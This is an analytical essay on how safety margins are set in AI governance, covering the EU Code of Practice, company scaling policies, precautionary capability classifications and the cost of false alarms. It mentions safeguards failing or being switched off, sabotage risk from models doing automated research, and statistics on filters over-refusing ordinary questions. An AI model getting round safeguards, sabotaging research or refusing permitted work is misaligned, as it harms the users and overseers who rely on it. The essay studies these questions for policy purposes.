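The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it define levels of risk for each danger, mainly by what a model can do, and decide which levels are acceptable. They must include a safety margin when they compare a model with those levels.

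The margin must suit the danger and allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the assessment is wrong (for instance, because of weak elicitation), or that safeguards fail or someone gets round them. The company should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes the requirement as quantifying the margin, but the Code prescribes neither a number nor a formula.

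These are sensible things to consider, and the clause on past accuracy is the most useful because a developer could turn it into a calculation. Suppose the developer has retested 19 older models with better methods and recorded how far each original score fell short. If the next model resembles those 19, there is a 1 in 20 chance that its shortfall will exceed all of theirs. Adding the largest past shortfall to the new score would therefore cover the new model's shortfall with about 95% confidence. With only four past models, the confidence would be 80%.

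Companies could still misuse the rule to set margins that are too large or too small. One could stack margins by adding a separate cautious allowance for each uncertainty. Another could raise its score to correct for weak elicitation and then count the same weakness again in the margin. A third could write a paragraph about every uncertainty and still choose a margin close to zero. To guard against this, the Code requires signatories to explain their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office. Regulators can then check the reasoning, but the public may see only a summary.

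### Buffers in the companies' own frameworks

Anthropic once set a fixed safety factor in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The policy called for at least a sixfold gap in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) between a model that passed its tests and one with a dangerous capability. Anthropic planned to repeat the tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, so the buffer left some room for a late or mistaken test.

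Anthropic's sixfold buffer was never well founded. The company admitted in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Elicitation was also a problem, because better prompts and tools typically improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. One good scaffold could therefore have used up the whole buffer without any further training.

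Anthropic dropped the number that month because, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. It replaced the number with informal estimates of how further progress would affect a model's abilities. The May 2025 version of the policy, which was in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, let the company keep its ordinary safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

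That was more honest than a number nobody could support, but it gave up the main advantage of a fixed factor. Outsiders could have disputed a claim that a test showed a sixfold gap much more easily than they can dispute "sufficiently far". Toxicologists also lacked good data in 1954, but their arbitrary factor of 100 at least gave later researchers something definite to test.

In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic went further and said that developers of highly capable models should make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely. This standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, which acts as a safety margin that grows with the strength of the argument required. But it is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone. It commits only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, to delaying its own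 models until it has such an argument.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, concludes that it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right, and the second is a downside that doesn't appear in any one company's risk assessment.

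Google DeepMind builds in a buffer by setting earlier thresholds. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Early-warning tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches these levels. In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these call for a proportionate response once a risk is significant but not yet critical. The same update raised the security standard for models that people could misuse.

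Each mistake does less harm when safeguards increase in several small steps instead of one large step. If a false alarm leads only to more testing and moderate safeguards, a company can set the threshold for that step low. The company still needs evidence for how far apart to set the thresholds, because a fast-improving model could pass two of them between rounds of testing.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with a High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with a Critical capability also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document matching its practices to the EU Code and California law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Much of OpenAI's caution has come from how it treats borderline results.

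### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards aimed mainly at biological weapons. Anthropic later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons, though it had not concluded that the model had passed the capability threshold for these safeguards.

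In one trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% on average with Opus 4, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Anthropic published both figures in the model's system card, so readers could see that the stricter classification was a decision and not a finding. But Anthropic gave no probability that the threshold had been passed, so nobody could work out how large the margin was.

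The decision was still easy to justify because being too lax would have been much worse than being too cautious. Too little caution might have helped someone start an epidemic, while too much meant that Anthropic spent money on filters and blocked some harmless questions from biologists. Anthropic (2026) later described the costs to the company as reasonable.

Later evidence has not settled whether the safeguards were necessary. According to WDBO, an American radio station, Anthropic has since said that Opus 4 was well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but the safeguards were adopted out of concern about novices. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, and found the results ambiguous. More powerful models had appeared by the time such studies ended.

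OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Here too, readers could see both the test results and the decision to go beyond them. OpenAI had begun strengthening its safeguards in June, as its models approached the High threshold, which made the precaution easier to take.

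Precautionary decisions can also do little to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would lead governments and other companies to act, but found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for doing so. A company that cannot rule out a danger has good reason to protect its own model, but saying so gives others little evidence that the danger is real.

A strict classification also gives no protection if the safeguards are switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. A larger margin on the capability score would not have helped. The EU Code rightly treats safeguard failure as a separate uncertainty.

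### What false alarms cost users

Safeguards have become more intrusive as models have improved. Zvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the filters on Claude Fable 5 react to about 5% of an ordinary user's questions, which a weaker model then answers. Whether that is too much depends on how rare dangerous questions are. Suppose one question in 100,000 comes from someone planning serious harm, and the filters catch every one. In a million questions, they would catch 10 and raise about 50,000 false alarms, or about 5,000 for each dangerous question.

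The filters are then worthwhile if missing one dangerous question is more than 5,000 times as bad as giving one harmless user a weaker answer. That seems likely for help with a biological weapon but is much less clear for help with an ordinary computer crime, so applying the same strictness to every subject would be hard to defend. Zvi argues that the realistic alternative was no release at all, which would have sent every question to the weaker model. Compared with that, even clumsy filters leave users better off.

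A decision that a threshold has not been reached also needs a visible standard. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biological threshold, which concerns help that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons. Zvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the work teams did with the model would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Zvi agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, Anthropic could accept a small increase with every model and never find one large enough to trigger the threshold.

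### Astra and the Critical threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites a recent security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios reported that OpenAI could not rule out critical capabilities.

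"Might meet" and "cannot rule out" could describe a 3% chance or a 60% chance, so the wording alone does not show how large a margin OpenAI applied. GPT-6 Astra's later success in AISI's Zero Energy test suggests the worry was reasonable, although nobody was defending the network.

Delay was the more harmful kind of precaution here because it would leave some software flaws open for longer. Software companies could have used a strong cyber model to find and repair their own flaws, and OpenAI itself argues that defenders should get such models before attackers find the flaws. Releasing the model first to trusted defenders would reduce that harm but would not remove the dangers of developing and testing it inside OpenAI, which the Critical threshold is also meant to cover.

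### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic had been moving towards a precautionary decision about automated research since February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required such a report only above the threshold. This was a good use of caution because the extra work produced evidence without obscuring the original judgment.

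The threshold has changed since then. Under the July 2026 policy, one way to cross it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to speed up progress further. The revision clarified that a constant or slowing rate would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Such a redefinition can change a classification even when the measured results stay the same. Anthropic recorded the change and the reason for it, so readers can at least check what difference it makes.

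The August risk report then put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true, but it didn't tell readers how close the result was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the models had not.

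On 9 November, the system card for Mythos 5.2 said that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is going.

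A company has good reason to act on expectations here, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and waiting for them means acting late. The published numbers also support the decision. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat the upper half of that interval as half of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. At that probability, declaring the threshold met is the better choice if missing it would be more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm, and few people would put the ratio lower than that. The calculation covers only the benchmark trend, and the threshold has other conditions.

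Outsiders cannot check the size of Anthropic's margin. In its filing, Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

A false alarm would burden Anthropic fairly little, because declaring the threshold met mainly leads to closer monitoring, more security research and outside review of its risk reports. It is therefore sensible to make the declaration early. For the same reason, if the danger is real, the declaration alone will not do much to reduce it.

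Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic took a more disruptive step on 30 November, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause delays useful products for customers and reduces the danger that outsiders will misuse a new model. But METR attributed much of the acceleration to models that Anthropic had never released, and a pause in releases does not by itself slow the research those models make possible.
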